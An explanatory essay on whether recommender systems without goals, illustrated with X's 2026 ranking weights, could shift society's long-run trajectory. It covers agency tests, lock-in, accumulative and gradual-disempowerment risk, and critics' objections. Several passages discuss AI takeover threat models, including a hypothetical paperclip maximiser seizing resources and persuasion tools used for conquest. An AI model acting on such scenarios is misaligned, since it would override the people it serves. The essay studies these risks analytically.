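# Long-run risks from recommender systems that have no goals of their own

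## How recommender systems work and what it means to say they have no goals

A recommender system is software that picks and orders a few items for a user from a very large number. Such systems produce the Facebook news feed, the YouTube homepage, the "For You" feed on X (formerly Twitter), and the suggestions on Netflix, Spotify and Amazon. Billions of people use them daily. In *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, Vendrov and Nixon estimate that people spent about a billion hours a day on Facebook in 2017, although recommenders did not choose everything those people saw.

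Most recommenders use records of past behaviour to predict how a given person will respond to a given item, and they place the items with the most promising predictions first. Platforms measure responses such as clicks, replies, shares and viewing time, and call them engagement. This procedure doesn't require the software to want anything or to take account of what happens after the next response. Yet some people worry that systems that handle one reader and one post at a time could change a society for generations.

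### From a few thousand posts to one feed

X offers the clearest view of how a recommender system works. On 13 August 2026 it published much of the code behind its For You feed. The release includes the parameters that set how much each kind of user response counts, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* (2026), though X withheld the systems that use its language model, Grok, to predict whether a post breaks the rules. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) point out in *A Code-Level Audit of X* that outsiders also cannot confirm that disclosed code is the code that runs. In an older X repository, they found 13 places where the running system depends on models, lists or settings that X had not released.

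When someone opens the app, the software first gathers candidate posts. One component, Thunder, supplies recent posts from accounts the person follows. Another, Phoenix, searches accounts the person doesn't follow for posts that suit their history. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walkthrough of the August code, reports a few thousand candidates at this stage, of which 50 remain after scoring and 35 reach the screen. Other platforms work in much the same order. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, uses a general description by Thorburn, Bengani and Stray in which a platform removes or flags posts that break its rules, narrows possibly millions of items to about 500, scores those, and then rearranges the result.

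The system next predicts how the reader will respond to each candidate post. It uses a ranking model, also part of Phoenix, which X describes as a transformer (the type of neural network behind chatbots) based on Grok. The model produces about sixty estimates for each post rather than text. These include how likely the reader is to like the post, reply to it, repost it, copy its link, report it, or follow, mute or block its author, and how many seconds the reader will spend on it. The model scores each post without access to the other candidates, so at this stage it cannot choose one post to prepare the reader for another.

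A separate step turns the estimates into one number:

score = Σ (weight of response *r* × predicted probability that this reader makes response *r*)

The sum runs over all the responses. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), and the blogger's walk-through give the same main weights for the August code: 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link, and −234 for a report. Antipov also lists weights of 1 for a repost and −43.2 for tapping "not interested".

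Suppose two posts compete for the top of one reader's feed. Post A is a photograph of a new puppy and post B is a complaint about cyclists. The weights below are X's from August 2026. The probabilities are invented, and the table shows only four of the responses.

| Response | Weight | A: probability | A: points | B: probability | B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.100 | 0.06 | 0.030 |
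| Reply | 5 | 0.01 | 0.050 | 0.06 | 0.300 |
| Repost | 1 | 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.01 | 0.010 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.001 | −0.043 | 0.002 | −0.086 |
| **Score** | | | **0.127** | | **0.254** |

The reader is more than three times as likely to like the puppy, but the complaint about cyclists still scores twice as high because it draws replies. A small change in the predictions could reverse the order. If the chance of a "not interested" tap on post B were five in a thousand instead of two, B would score 0.124 and fall just behind the puppy. When the reader and author follow each other, X also raises the reply weight for the author's original posts from 5 to 20, which would bring the puppy's score to 0.277 and put it ahead of the complaint.

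People misread these weights soon after the release. They divided 234 by 0.5 and claimed that one report cancels 468 likes. Antipov reports that X added a note the next day explaining that the weights multiply the predicted probability that a particular viewer will act, not the number of likes or reports a post has already collected. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it would have little effect without a large weight.

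The software then adjusts the summed scores. Posts from accounts the reader doesn't follow keep 75% of their score. An author's second post in the same feed keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75%, and so on down to a floor of 25%. The software may also move one post by a little-known author up to about fifteenth place, and it spaces out posts that are too similar. Finally, it removes posts that X's visibility rules exclude for this reader, which is why it selects 50 posts to show 35.

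As the reader scrolls, the platform logs what happens, and engineers train later versions of the model on these records. The details of logging matter. According to Antipov, X counts a negative reaction for ranking only if the post reached the person in the home feed, so reports from a crowd that opened a post through a link in a group chat should not have the same effect as reports from the home feed. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (2023) that the data matter more than the code, because two different algorithms trained on the same records will usually behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different sets.

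Retraining creates a feedback loop in which recommendations change behaviour and the changed behaviour trains the next recommendations. The loop can exist even if the system is myopic, meaning that its training uses only the immediate response to each recommendation. The likes, replies and seconds of viewing in X's formula are immediate responses. So are most of the signals that Meta names in *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026), its account of how Facebook infers a person's interests from the posts they like, comment on and watch. Meta has also begun to let people type what they want to see, which gives the ranking information other than behaviour.

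### The company's aim, the ranking objective and a plan

"The algorithm wants to keep you scrolling" runs together three claims that can come apart.

The company that runs X aims to increase the time users spend active on it, and people there act to achieve this. In October 2026, X's owner, Elon Musk, announced a model that better predicts how long a person will spend on a post, and another that finds posts people read to the end. He shared a chart of the daily seconds that users spend active on X with the announcement, as Tom's Guide reported in *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*.

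The ranking objective is the number a recommender is built to raise, and the company that runs the system chooses it. At X this is the weighted sum, which only loosely matches the company's aim. In the August code each predicted second of viewing had a weight of 0.004, so 125 predicted seconds added as much to the sum as a like predicted with certainty. The sum can also include things other than engagement. Brown reproduces an illustrative formula from Thorburn, Bengani and Stray that gives 1 point for a like, 3 for a comment and 10 for a share, and subtracts 7 for low-quality news and 10 for clickbait, each multiplied by its probability. Vendrov and Nixon's complaint that platforms optimise for metrics "only weakly correlated with what users care about" is about the choice of objective, so a company could address it by changing the formula without changing the predictor.

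People at companies constantly revise the objective by looking at what the ranking produces and changing the numbers. In 2023, according to figures that Bekavac and Mayer cite, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like at Twitter; in August 2026 the ratio was 10. In early December 2026, a user named Mick read the code and reported in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that a like had a weight of 0.708 and "not interested" a weight of −55.72. He also found labels for posts written to solicit replies. According to X, a post with such a label gets no credit for predicted replies, although Mick could not confirm that the last switch needed for this was on. If it was, and if post B carried the label, B's score in the table would drop to −0.046.

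A plan would require the system to represent what its recommendations will lead to and to choose recommendations for the sake of those results. A simple click predictor has no such plan. Training pushes the network towards accurate estimates, not towards more clicks, so a network that correctly predicts that nobody will click on anything does its job perfectly. The pressure towards engagement comes from the sorting step, a few lines of code that put the items with the highest estimates on top.

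### Two tests of agency

Agency here means choosing actions for their expected consequences, so that the choice would change if the consequences did. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several tests for agency, which do not all give the same result for a recommender.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is the more permissive test. On this view, a system counts as an agent if it is useful to understand its behaviour as an attempt to achieve some objective. A best-seller list does not count, because anyone who knows last week's sales can write out the list, and supposing that it is trying to promote popular books would not help them predict anything more.

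A click predictor with a sorting step is a less clear case. Few people could follow its millions of parameters, and describing it as "trying to get a click" lets us correctly predict the rise of teasing headlines. But the description works only over a short range. Someone who used it to predict that the feed would show a dull post today, because dull posts build a loyal reader by spring, would predict badly. The stance therefore supports attributing to the system an objective about the next click, but no objective beyond it.

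*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a causal criterion for agency. Roughly, an agent is a system that would adapt its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions influenced the world in a different way. In the paper's example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares on ice. It lands where it heads with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left, so the mouse finds it 70% of the time by heading right (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) and 30% of the time by heading left. If the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, the mouse starts to head left, so it meets the criterion. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not meet it, because the rock would not change if the pipe were wider.

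The best-seller list also fails. If appearing on the list began to put buyers off, sales would change and so would next week's titles, but the rule "sort by sales" would not change.

Whether the click predictor passes the test depends on what one counts as part of the system. Suppose that from tomorrow every reader who sees an angry post closes their account within a month. A model whose parameters no longer change will give the same estimates for the same inputs, so it fails. Kenton and colleagues conclude the same about a thermostat, which would not adapt if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, and about most trained policies once training has stopped. But they add that the process that creates a system may pass the test even when the system fails it. The thermostat's designers, for example, would have built something else if they had known about the cooler.

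Retraining allows a recommender to adapt to changes in what earns an immediate click. If readers grew tired of angry posts and stopped clicking on them, the new records would show it, the next model would lower its estimates, and the feed would change. The predictor and its retraining together therefore have a limited kind of agency. They do not adapt in this way when angry posts lead readers to close their accounts weeks later. In a myopic system, each training example pairs a post with the response that immediately followed, so an angry post that drew a click stays in the records as a success even if the reader closes the account four weeks later. Closures change which readers remain in the data but do not lower the scores of the posts that caused them. If anything corrects the feed, it will probably be an employee who notices the falling numbers and changes a weight. Recommenders trained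 by reinforcement learning on rewards that arrive later are a harder case.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the causal criterion's result depends on how the modeller draws the diagram. Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds an agent in the mouse example only if the diagram includes extra variables for the rules that govern each part of the mouse's world, although the diagrams with and without these variables describe essentially the same situation. The paper proposes replacing the yes-or-no test with a continuous measure based on how well assuming a goal predicts behaviour. This is closer to Dennett's view and seems to suit recommenders better, because they differ from one another by degrees.

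The dispute changes little for the simple click predictor. On either test, no part of it selects a post because of how the post will affect the reader, or the reader's society, next year. In that sense, such systems have no goals of their own. The people who run them have goals, as do the politicians and advertisers who learn what kinds of posts rank highly.

### What "long-run" means here

A society's long-run trajectory is the course of its values, institutions and capacities over generations. The spread of mass literacy changed that trajectory, but a change of government does not if the next government can undo it.

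An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Because the loss must be permanent, a collapse that killed billions would not qualify if the survivors' descendants fully recovered.

A risk factor makes a catastrophe more likely but cannot cause one by itself. For example, widespread distrust of health authorities would not end civilisation, but it could let a containable pandemic spread out of control.

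Lock-in is a state in which some feature of a society stays fixed for a very long time and is hard to reverse. The feature may be terrible, like a dictatorship that no later generation can remove, or harmless, like a keyboard layout. Lock-in can happen without anyone intending it, which is why it comes up in discussions of software that has no goals.

The question is whether systems that mostly predict the next response could alter a society's long-run trajectory through diffuse effects, which are small for each person or decision but spread over very many of them. One answer is that these effects could be decisive, because slight shifts in what billions of people see, repeated for decades and built into institutions, might settle which values and habits of judgement survive. A more modest answer is that recommenders are a risk factor that leaves societies less able to handle wars, pandemics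 or dangerous technologies. Vendrov and Nixon suggest that recommenders closer to what users would want on reflection might instead improve social stability and wisdom, and so help to reduce existential risk. They call the idea speculative, and in a 2021 update they conceded that the evidence tying concrete harms to recommenders was "quite weak". A third answer is that diffuse effects have a negligible influence on the long-run trajectory because they are too small, they fade, people reverse them, or larger forces swamp them.

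## The case that their diffuse effects could change the long-run future

The claim that slight shifts in billions of feeds could settle a society's long-run trajectory rests on five premises:

1. Feeds take up a large share of people's waking attention.
2. Ranking shifts that attention in a consistent direction.
3. The small shifts accumulate instead of fading or cancelling out.
4. Culture and institutions hold the accumulated change in place.
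5. No single incident alarms people enough to make them correct it.

If all five premises are true, software that only predicts clicks could redirect a society without anyone intending it. The argument depends on all five, so someone who gives each premise a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all five together a chance of about 17%.

### Attention and its direction

Vendrov and Nixon count a billion hours a day spent on Facebook in 2017, more than a billion on YouTube in 2019, and 140 million on Netflix in 2017. They use 2.4 billion hours a day as a rough total. That is an average of 19 minutes a day for each of the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, or about 2% of a 16-hour waking day.

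On those figures, feeds did not take up a large share of humanity's time. But the figures are old, leave out TikTok and Instagram, and average in billions of people who had no internet. Share of time may also be the wrong measure. Someone who spends half an hour a day on a feed might get nearly all of their political news there, and the feed would then shape their picture of the government far more than their picture of their own street.

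A commercial motive could push these effects in a consistent direction. Tristan Harris worked in technology before co-founding the Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group. In Goldman Sachs' *Tristan Harris*, an interview about the documentary *The Social Dilemma*, he argues that social media users are the product, not the customer, and so are "worth more when we're addicted, distracted, polarized" than when they are free and well informed. If a platform uses the same weights for all its readers, and complaints about cyclists draw more replies than posts about puppies in almost every town, the feed will rank complaints higher in almost every town. These small pushes would add up across the population.

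Ranking could also matter if it pushed different people in different directions. Suppose Alice joins a social network with a slight preference for blue over green. She lingers on blue posts, so the network shows her more of them, and some of the extra ones are unusually persuasive. Her preference grows, and she eventually sees so little about green that she forgets what anyone liked about it. Bob, who started with a slight preference for green, goes the other way.

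Alice and Bob have both become harder to persuade, although their society is no bluer on average than before. This matters for lock-in because a society in which nobody changes their mind can stay stuck with a bad idea. The worst case would be an ideology that teaches its followers to dismiss criticism and spreads through feeds that rarely show them any. People who make this argument concede that the evidence on whether recommenders polarise their users is inconclusive.

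Ranking that pushes everyone in the same direction makes society's values drift, while ranking that pushes each person further towards what they already believed entrenches existing values. An advocate of the strong version can rely on either mechanism, but evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

### How small shifts could last

Suppose a feed shows equal amounts of angry and calm material, and each year the ranking and people's reactions to it raise the ratio of angry to calm by 1%. After 70 years, the feed shows about twice as much angry material as calm.

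Now suppose the yearly push stays the same, but a third of the accumulated shift wears off each year because readers get bored or engineers change the weights. The ratio never rises much above 1.03, and the angry share stays below 51% however long the process runs. The two cases differ only in whether the effect fades, so we can't predict the long-run outcome from the size of the yearly push alone.

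Advocates of the strong version argue that a shift in values might not fade, because people who have come to hold new values usually have no wish to return to the old ones. A scam victim may realize a week later what happened and go to the police, because the scam didn't change the victim's standards. A generation that grew up with feeds, however, might have learned to judge a claim by how many people shared it. If so, it wouldn't miss slower methods, and it would teach its children to judge claims the same way. Schools, newspapers and political parties run by that generation would keep the change from reversing.

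Recommender systems could change the long-run future without causing an existential catastrophe. People's values have changed many times, and later generations usually approve of the changes. In the scenario closest to a catastrophe, people consent, step by step, to comfortable and shallow lives that earlier generations would have considered a waste. Whether that future would be so bad depends partly on what makes a life go well, and we can't learn that from data about feeds.

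### Why nobody might correct the course

In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026), Li, Jiang and Liu use "trajectory neglect" to mean underestimating harms that build up over a history of use, because safety assessments concentrate on vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents. They write mainly about chatbots and use social media as the precedent. For example, a moderator who checks a teenager's feed one post at a time could find that every post follows the platform's rules, even though the feed as a whole keeps inviting comparisons with people who are richer and better looking.

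They give three reasons why such harms are hard to see. First, nothing happens that would make the news. If a chatbot gives dangerous instructions, anyone can copy and inspect the text, but there is no such record when people slowly become less willing to consider other views. Second, causes are hard to separate. If someone becomes lonelier while using a service, the service may have made them lonelier, loneliness may have led them to the service, or both. Third, researchers have to decide what to measure, for how long and against what baseline, and an average may hide a group of users who do badly.

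Li and colleagues rightly conclude that a harm's low visibility doesn't show that it matters less. But the same three reasons would also explain why nobody could see a harm that did not exist. They partly address this by asking anyone who alleges a cumulative harm to name the bad outcome and study how it relates to use. They claim that these harms also deserve serious attention, not that they are as severe as existential threats.

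A related argument is that people are too quick to think they understand recommenders. Users upload hundreds of hours of video to YouTube every minute, so no engineer can watch more than a tiny fraction of what the system ranks. Someone who knows the ranking formula may still have little idea of what it promotes. This is a good reason to be humble about the effects, but it doesn't show whether they are harmful.

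Even people who noticed a harm might be unable to stop it. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch tells several stories in which AI leads to human extinction without any single person or machine being the cause. A RAAP is a process that runs in much the same way whichever agents carry out its parts. Wars and economies are his more obvious examples. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, says that in such cases a market's structure, including its monopolies and regulators, explains the outcome better than any particular firm's decisions.

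Suppose one platform lowered the weight on replies to discourage quarrels. If some of its users left for a rival that still rewarded quarrels, the first platform would lose advertising and might change the weight back. Companies could plausibly fail to correct a known problem in this way, even if every executive involved disliked the result and the software had no goals. But Critch's stories involve much more capable automation than a news feed, so they lend little support to the idea that competition between feeds could end in extinction.

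Harris also blames incentives more than technology, as the title of 80,000 Hours' *Tristan Harris on the need to change the incentives of social media* suggests. In the interview, he discusses what recommenders might do under better incentives. The show notes describe recommendation algorithms as potentially the largest tool for mass coordination ever, able to educate and organise people better than anything before. Feeds powerful enough to ruin a society's judgement may also be able to improve it, so we can't infer from the size of their influence whether the long-run effect is good or bad.

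According to *Tristan Harris*, an episode of the podcast The Great Simplification, Harris's organisation has since turned from social media to AI, after people inside AI laboratories warned him in early 2023 of a dangerous jump in capabilities. The episode describes the risks from AI as "orders of magnitude larger".

### Collapse without a decisive moment

In 2020 some people tried to justify worrying about recommenders by borrowing a premise from the case for worrying about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. The premise, called the orthogonality thesis, is that a system's level of intelligence places no limit on what its final goal might be. A superintelligent machine with the trivial goal of making paperclips could be lethal, since it might seize the world's resources to make them. The argument was that people therefore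 shouldn't dismiss a powerful optimiser just because its task is to recommend videos, and that recommenders were then the most sophisticated optimisers in existence, with more money behind them than GPT-3, the leading language model of the day.

The comparison of budgets is out of date, but the more basic problem is that the argument treats a recommender like an agent that plans. The paperclip machine is dangerous because it can work out that people might switch it off and that they contain useful atoms. A click predictor with a sorting step does no such planning, however much a company spends on its accuracy. The orthogonality thesis, that a capable agent might have any goal, gives no reason to think that a system without plans will behave like a capable agent.

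Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes how AI could lead to catastrophe without a superintelligent planner. On her accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's ability to absorb shocks, until a triggering event causes a collapse from which society cannot recover. She contrasts this with the decisive hypothesis, the AI version of the usual view that a catastrophe is a sudden event. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, uses the word "catastrophe" for a single decisive event and not for a combination of events that is "bad in sum".

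She compares this to climate change, in which each emission of greenhouse gas does almost nothing by itself. In her account, disruptions begin locally, then amplify one another as they spread along the connections between economic, political and military systems. Past some threshold, a shock that a healthy society would have survived brings down several systems at once.

Her illustration is set in 2040. Fakes and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and surveillance has eroded trust in governments. Then a cyberattack cuts the power on three continents, markets crash, and riots follow. Because people no longer trust official information or each other, governments cannot restore order or cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

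Recommenders have a small part in this scenario. Kasirzadeh imagines AI assistants inside them that steadily pressure people and adapt to how each person responds, which is more than a click predictor does. An ordinary feed could contribute some of the distrust that makes the blackout so hard to manage, but it could not cause the blackout.

Her argument does not need culture and institutions to hold a shift in values in place for centuries, because the collapse itself would make the damage permanent. But she does need a triggering event and a reason to think that recovery would be impossible. To the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, she replies that the modern world is far more connected, and that COVID-19 spread from one region to disrupt economies everywhere. This is good evidence that shocks travel quickly, but economies also recovered from COVID-19,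 so the example does not show that a connected world would fail to recover from a worse shock.

Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting disruptions. She agrees that the complexity is real and proposes monitoring for critical thresholds and early signs of instability. She doesn't estimate where the thresholds are, so someone who accepts the accumulative hypothesis can't yet say, even roughly, how much of society's margin of safety today's recommenders have used up.

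### Recommenders as a risk factor

The weaker version of the case treats recommenders only as a risk factor, a concept Ord uses in his work on existential risk. It doesn't claim that they could determine the long-run future by themselves. For example, if a virus much deadlier than COVID-19 began to spread while most feeds were full of a political scandal, people might take the virus seriously a few weeks too late. The same distraction could affect the scientists and officials whose attention matters most.

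This weaker version assumes much less than the strong one. Feeds must influence what people attend to or believe, but the influence only has to be present when the crisis arrives. It need not accumulate over generations, and the argument would still hold if people completely reversed it ten years later. But the weaker version also requires that there is a serious danger from some other source, that public judgement affects how that danger turns out, and that recommenders make that judgement worse on balance. The last is not obvious, since feeds also spread warnings quickly.

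A small effect on a large risk can still be important. In an example with invented numbers, a society faces a 20% chance of a crisis that could destroy it, and if the crisis comes, there is a 50% chance that people will mishandle it.

| | Without the effect of feeds | With the effect of feeds |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the crisis | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of mishandling it | 50% | 50.5% |
| Chance of catastrophe | 10% | 10.1% |

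Feeds have raised a 10% risk of catastrophe to 10.1%, an increase of one chance in a thousand. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, that increase amounts to 8 million expected deaths, before counting future generations.

The arithmetic shows why people who care about existential risk take tiny effects seriously, but it is not evidence that the half-point change in the second row is real. The effect may be too small to measure, and nobody can rerun the century to check. The conclusion also depends on the effect's sign, because an equally small improvement in public judgement would save 8 million lives in expectation.

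*Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020), an essay on the website of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, is the fullest early statement of the weaker version. Kokotajlo, who labels the essay as speculation, lists six kinds of tool for changing minds, from the data analysis that political campaigns already use to imagined drugs that make people suggestible. One kind is recommenders, which he calls "feeders". He writes that most people already get their news from such systems, and he thinks selective reporting is a bigger problem there than fake news.

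Kokotajlo expects these tools to improve slowly while defences also improve, so society's collective reasoning gets worse, but not massively so. He thinks this could still matter, because a society that reasons worse is slower to notice and solve any problem, including controlling advanced AI. It might also be more prone to revolutions, terrorism and world war.

He points out that a tool can be important without being very persuasive. If it helps an idea spread 10% faster than a rival in each round of sharing, and both start with the same number of followers, the idea will have 2.6 times as many followers as its rival after ten rounds. He predicts fewer and more powerful ideologies, because larger ones would have more money and data to build better tools. Others have suggested that the number of ideologies might stay the same while each becomes harder to leave. Either change would make compromise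 more difficult.

The essay's weak point is its account of the recent past. Kokotajlo believes that collective reasoning deteriorated in the decade or so before 2020, despite search engines and Wikipedia, but this is an impression he doesn't support with measurements. He gave a 5% chance that persuasion tools were a more important cause to work on than AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, but still thought someone should look into it.

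One version of the essay had the subtitle "AI takeover without AGI or agency?" Kokotajlo later called that wording a mistake, after a reader asked why systems without goals would want to take over. He still thought that a persuasion tool could play a part in something like a takeover. In his deliberately silly example, some people program a tool to make its audience care only about paperclips, try it on themselves as a joke, and find that it works. They keep using it and set out to conquer everyone else. He thought it more realistic that people would use such tools to become more devoted to an ideology they already hold. In both cases people supply the agency, as they would have to if a recommender without goals were used for conquest.

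Hewitt, Lin and colleagues (2026) extend the concern beyond feeds, using the term "epistemic risks" for threats to humanity's collective ability to form accurate beliefs and reason well. They name three mechanisms by which AI could cause a general decline in this ability: persuasion and manipulation, people's habit of leaving their thinking to machines, and feedback loops. Feedback loops fit a simple recommender best, because they don't require a system to have a message of its own or to be able to answer questions.

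In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a catastrophe that happens in small steps, without any AI system seizing power. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present because people deliberately steer them, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and because they depend on human labour and thought. Even a selfish government has to keep its workers and soldiers alive and reasonably cooperative. If AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken. Companies that profit from the change can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes further replacement easier. Eventually, people might permanently lose the ability to command resources or affect outcomes, and they might not survive.

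Their discussion of culture is the part most relevant to recommenders. They treat ideas and customs as competitors that survive by spreading, sometimes because they help people and sometimes because they exploit people's weaknesses. Culture has always depended on human hosts, so a custom that badly damaged its community tended to disappear when that community lost out to others, which limited the harm. AI systems that could create, spread and consume culture would remove this limit, because a destructive idea could then thrive without healthy human hosts.

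Kulveit and colleagues treat recommenders as an early sign of what is to come. They say that recommendation algorithms have already made content more addictive and that creators tailor their work to what these systems promote. But a feed that ranks human posts for human readers still depends on people to write and read them. By the paper's own standard, such a feed is more like the printing press, which changed how culture spread without replacing the people who made it. The comparison will become less apt as AI systems write more of the posts. The paper also lists the dangers of social media algorithms among those that society has "slowly and painfully" learned to recognise. If so, people can notice a diffuse harm without waiting for a disaster, which counts against the last premise of the strong version.

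### What Vendrov and Nixon's estimate counts

Vendrov and Nixon made the best-known attempt to quantify the harm. Their 2.4 billion hours a day add up to about 100 million years of human time every year. They assume that people would feel 1% better during this time if recommenders served what users want on reflection. This implies a loss of 1 million quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) a year, where one QALY is a year of life in full health.

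For risks from AI, they use a figure of 3 billion QALYs a year from 80,000 Hours. That is 3,000 times their estimate of the direct harm from recommenders. They say the direct harm could easily be two orders of magnitude larger or smaller, which gives a range from 10,000 to 100 million QALYs a year. Even the top of that range is only a thirtieth of the figure for AI.

The million QALYs cover only the quality of the hours that people spend on the services, not wars that feeds might make more likely or values that feeds might entrench. Vendrov and Nixon mention larger effects on the rest of people's lives and possible benefits for existential risk, but they do not quantify them. The estimate is therefore not evidence for or against the claim that recommenders could change the long-run trajectory. It does show that someone can consider recommenders an important problem based only on the quality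 of the time people spend using them.

Vendrov and Nixon's main argument for working on recommenders was that it would help with the alignment of AGI. Both kinds of system have to learn what people want from limited and unreliable feedback, and withstand attempts to manipulate them. Intelligence agencies and advertisers attack large recommenders constantly, so a company that deploys a new safeguard soon finds out whether it works, whereas a researcher with a purely theoretical proposal for AGI might wait decades for such a test. This argument mostly holds even if recommenders do little harm, so Vendrov and Nixon could accept Rohin Shah's criticism of their evidence for concrete harms without giving up the argument.

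They guess that solving the alignment of recommenders would solve between 1% and 10% of the problem for AGI. They multiply this by an estimate from 80,000 Hours that doubling the effort on AI safety, then about $10 million a year, would reduce the risk by about 1%, which gives a reduction in AI risk of between 0.01% and 0.1%. Applied to 3 billion QALYs, that is worth between 300,000 and 3 million QALYs a year, about the same as the direct benefit to users. They nevertheless score the benefit to AGI alignment higher, at 23 to 26 points, than the direct benefit, at 20 to 23. Vendrov adds that he has "very low confidence that these numbers mean anything".

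The case for using recommenders as a testing ground is also weaker than it was. Human feedback and manipulation can now also be studied in chatbots, which are widely used and have more in common with the systems researchers worry about.

Vendrov and Nixon thought the most serious objection was that companies would solve the problem anyway. In their model, firms hold back because the research is risky and rivals could copy the results, but they will invest heavily once someone shows that better recommenders are practical and profitable. Their median guess was that 10 to 30 researchers working for three to five years could bring that demonstration forward by about three years. If this model is right, the strong version fails, because companies will fix today's recommenders for commercial reasons before the harms lock in. But if Harris is right that distracted and polarised users are worth more,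 companies have no commercial reason to fix their recommenders.

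## The case that the effects are too small, too slow or too uncertain to matter

In comments on Vendrov and Nixon's post, Rohin Shah, a research scientist on DeepMind's technical AGI safety team, questioned whether anything is wrong with companies' recommenders. He and other critics have raised five objections. Some are that we lack good reason to believe the effect is large. Others are that the effect, even if large, is not existential or should not be a priority.

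| Objection | Premise it attacks | What follows if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence of harm is weak | Feeds noticeably change what people feel, believe or do | We have no good reason to believe in a large effect |
| Nobody knows which changes would help | People could improve matters by changing the ranking | The effects may be large, but working on them is a poor bet |
| Every alternative also selects content | Ranking takes people somewhere they would not have gone anyway | Recommenders may add little to what editors and users already do |
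| The harms are ordinary social harms | The damage could become permanent | The effects may be large and bad without being existential |
| Faster changes will overtake them | Small shifts have decades in which to build up | The effects may be real, but other work is more urgent |

### Weak evidence of harm

Vendrov and Nixon began with a list of side effects that included damaged relationships, reduced cognitive capacity and political radicalisation, and they supported it with four links. Shah ignored two of them because they were news articles, which he considers "roughly uncorrelated with the truth". Another was a study of what users believe about Facebook's algorithm, which if anything described people using Facebook to maintain their relationships. The last was a paper on phones and cognitive capacity. Shah distrusted it because it was a single study, and he asked why anyone should blame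 recommenders when the cause could just as easily be email.

One critic of a post by Ivan Vendrov wasn't convinced either way about whether there was a major problem. Vendrov conceded the point in 2021, writing that he had come around to the same view of the evidence over the previous year and that the post should have given its claims of a major problem less prominence. The concession didn't affect his main argument, which was about AGI alignment, but the argument that recommenders are changing a society's trajectory depends on the effects being real.

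Other critics point to studies that found small effects. One commenter on the post quoted Orben and Przybylski's finding that digital technology use explains at most 0.4% of the variation in adolescents' well-being, a share they judged too small to warrant a change in policy. It corresponds to a correlation of about −0.06. Suppose a teenager with average use and well-being increased her use until it exceeded that of 84% of her peers. If the whole correlation were causal, we would expect her well-being to slip from the 50th percentile to between the 47th and 48th.

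A small average effect can hide serious harm to a few people. The preprint *Two common practices that minimize evidence of risks associated with the use of social media* criticises the practice of reporting correlations without asking how much the risk rises for heavy users. For example, if 10 of 100 teenagers who use social media very heavily are depressed, compared with 45 of 900 other teenagers, the heavy users are twice as likely to be depressed (10% against 5%), yet heavy use explains only about 0.4% of the variation in who is depressed. The preprint also criticises analyses that combine different activities, different outcomes, and girls with boys.

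The relationship between social media use and well-being may also be nonlinear. Mathew Ingram, who writes a technology newsletter, describes a three-year study of more than 100,000 Australian school students in which moderate users of social media reported the best well-being. If abstainers and heavy users both do worse than moderate users, a straight line fitted to the data can be nearly flat even though heavy users have much lower well-being than moderate users. The World Happiness Report (2026) instead examines the risk of depression and anxiety among people who use social media for five or more hours a day, which often rises more for girls. Mansfield and colleagues (2025) examined influential reviews of the subject and traced the limits of the evidence to problems of method, so neither side should be very confident.

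These studies also bear only indirectly on a society's long-run trajectory, because they measure how teenagers feel rather than how a country forms its judgements. And "digital technology use" covers a lot besides recommenders. In the University of Bristol's *Protecting adolescent mental health requires regulating algorithms, not just screen time*, a summary of research with young people, participants described content that at first comforted or informed them but became a burden when the feed kept repeating it. A study of total screen time would not distinguish these participants from someone who spent the same hours messaging friends.

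In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, a 2024 review in Nature, Budak and colleagues argued that public commentary overstates how much false and inflammatory content the average person sees, how much algorithms are to blame for that exposure, and how much social media causes wider problems such as polarisation. A narrow fringe of people who seek out such content account for much of the exposure. This is good evidence against the idea that feeds are steadily misinforming whole populations. It is weaker evidence against a slow shift in what people pay attention to, because a feed could change what a country argues about without showing anyone a falsehood.

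The evidence on radicalisation conflicts. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which YouTube users consistently moved from milder to more extreme content. A commenter on Vendrov and Nixon's post quoted a paper which found that, in late 2019, YouTube's algorithm recommended almost no conspiracy theorists or white identitarians and favoured mainstream partisan channels such as Fox News. Both findings could be right if users looked for extreme material themselves, or if YouTube's 2019 changes to its recommender removed an earlier effect.

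### The cost of waiting for proof

Recommenders can cause a harm even if nobody has traced it to them. A study that finds no harm should reassure us only to the extent that it was likely to detect the harm if it existed.

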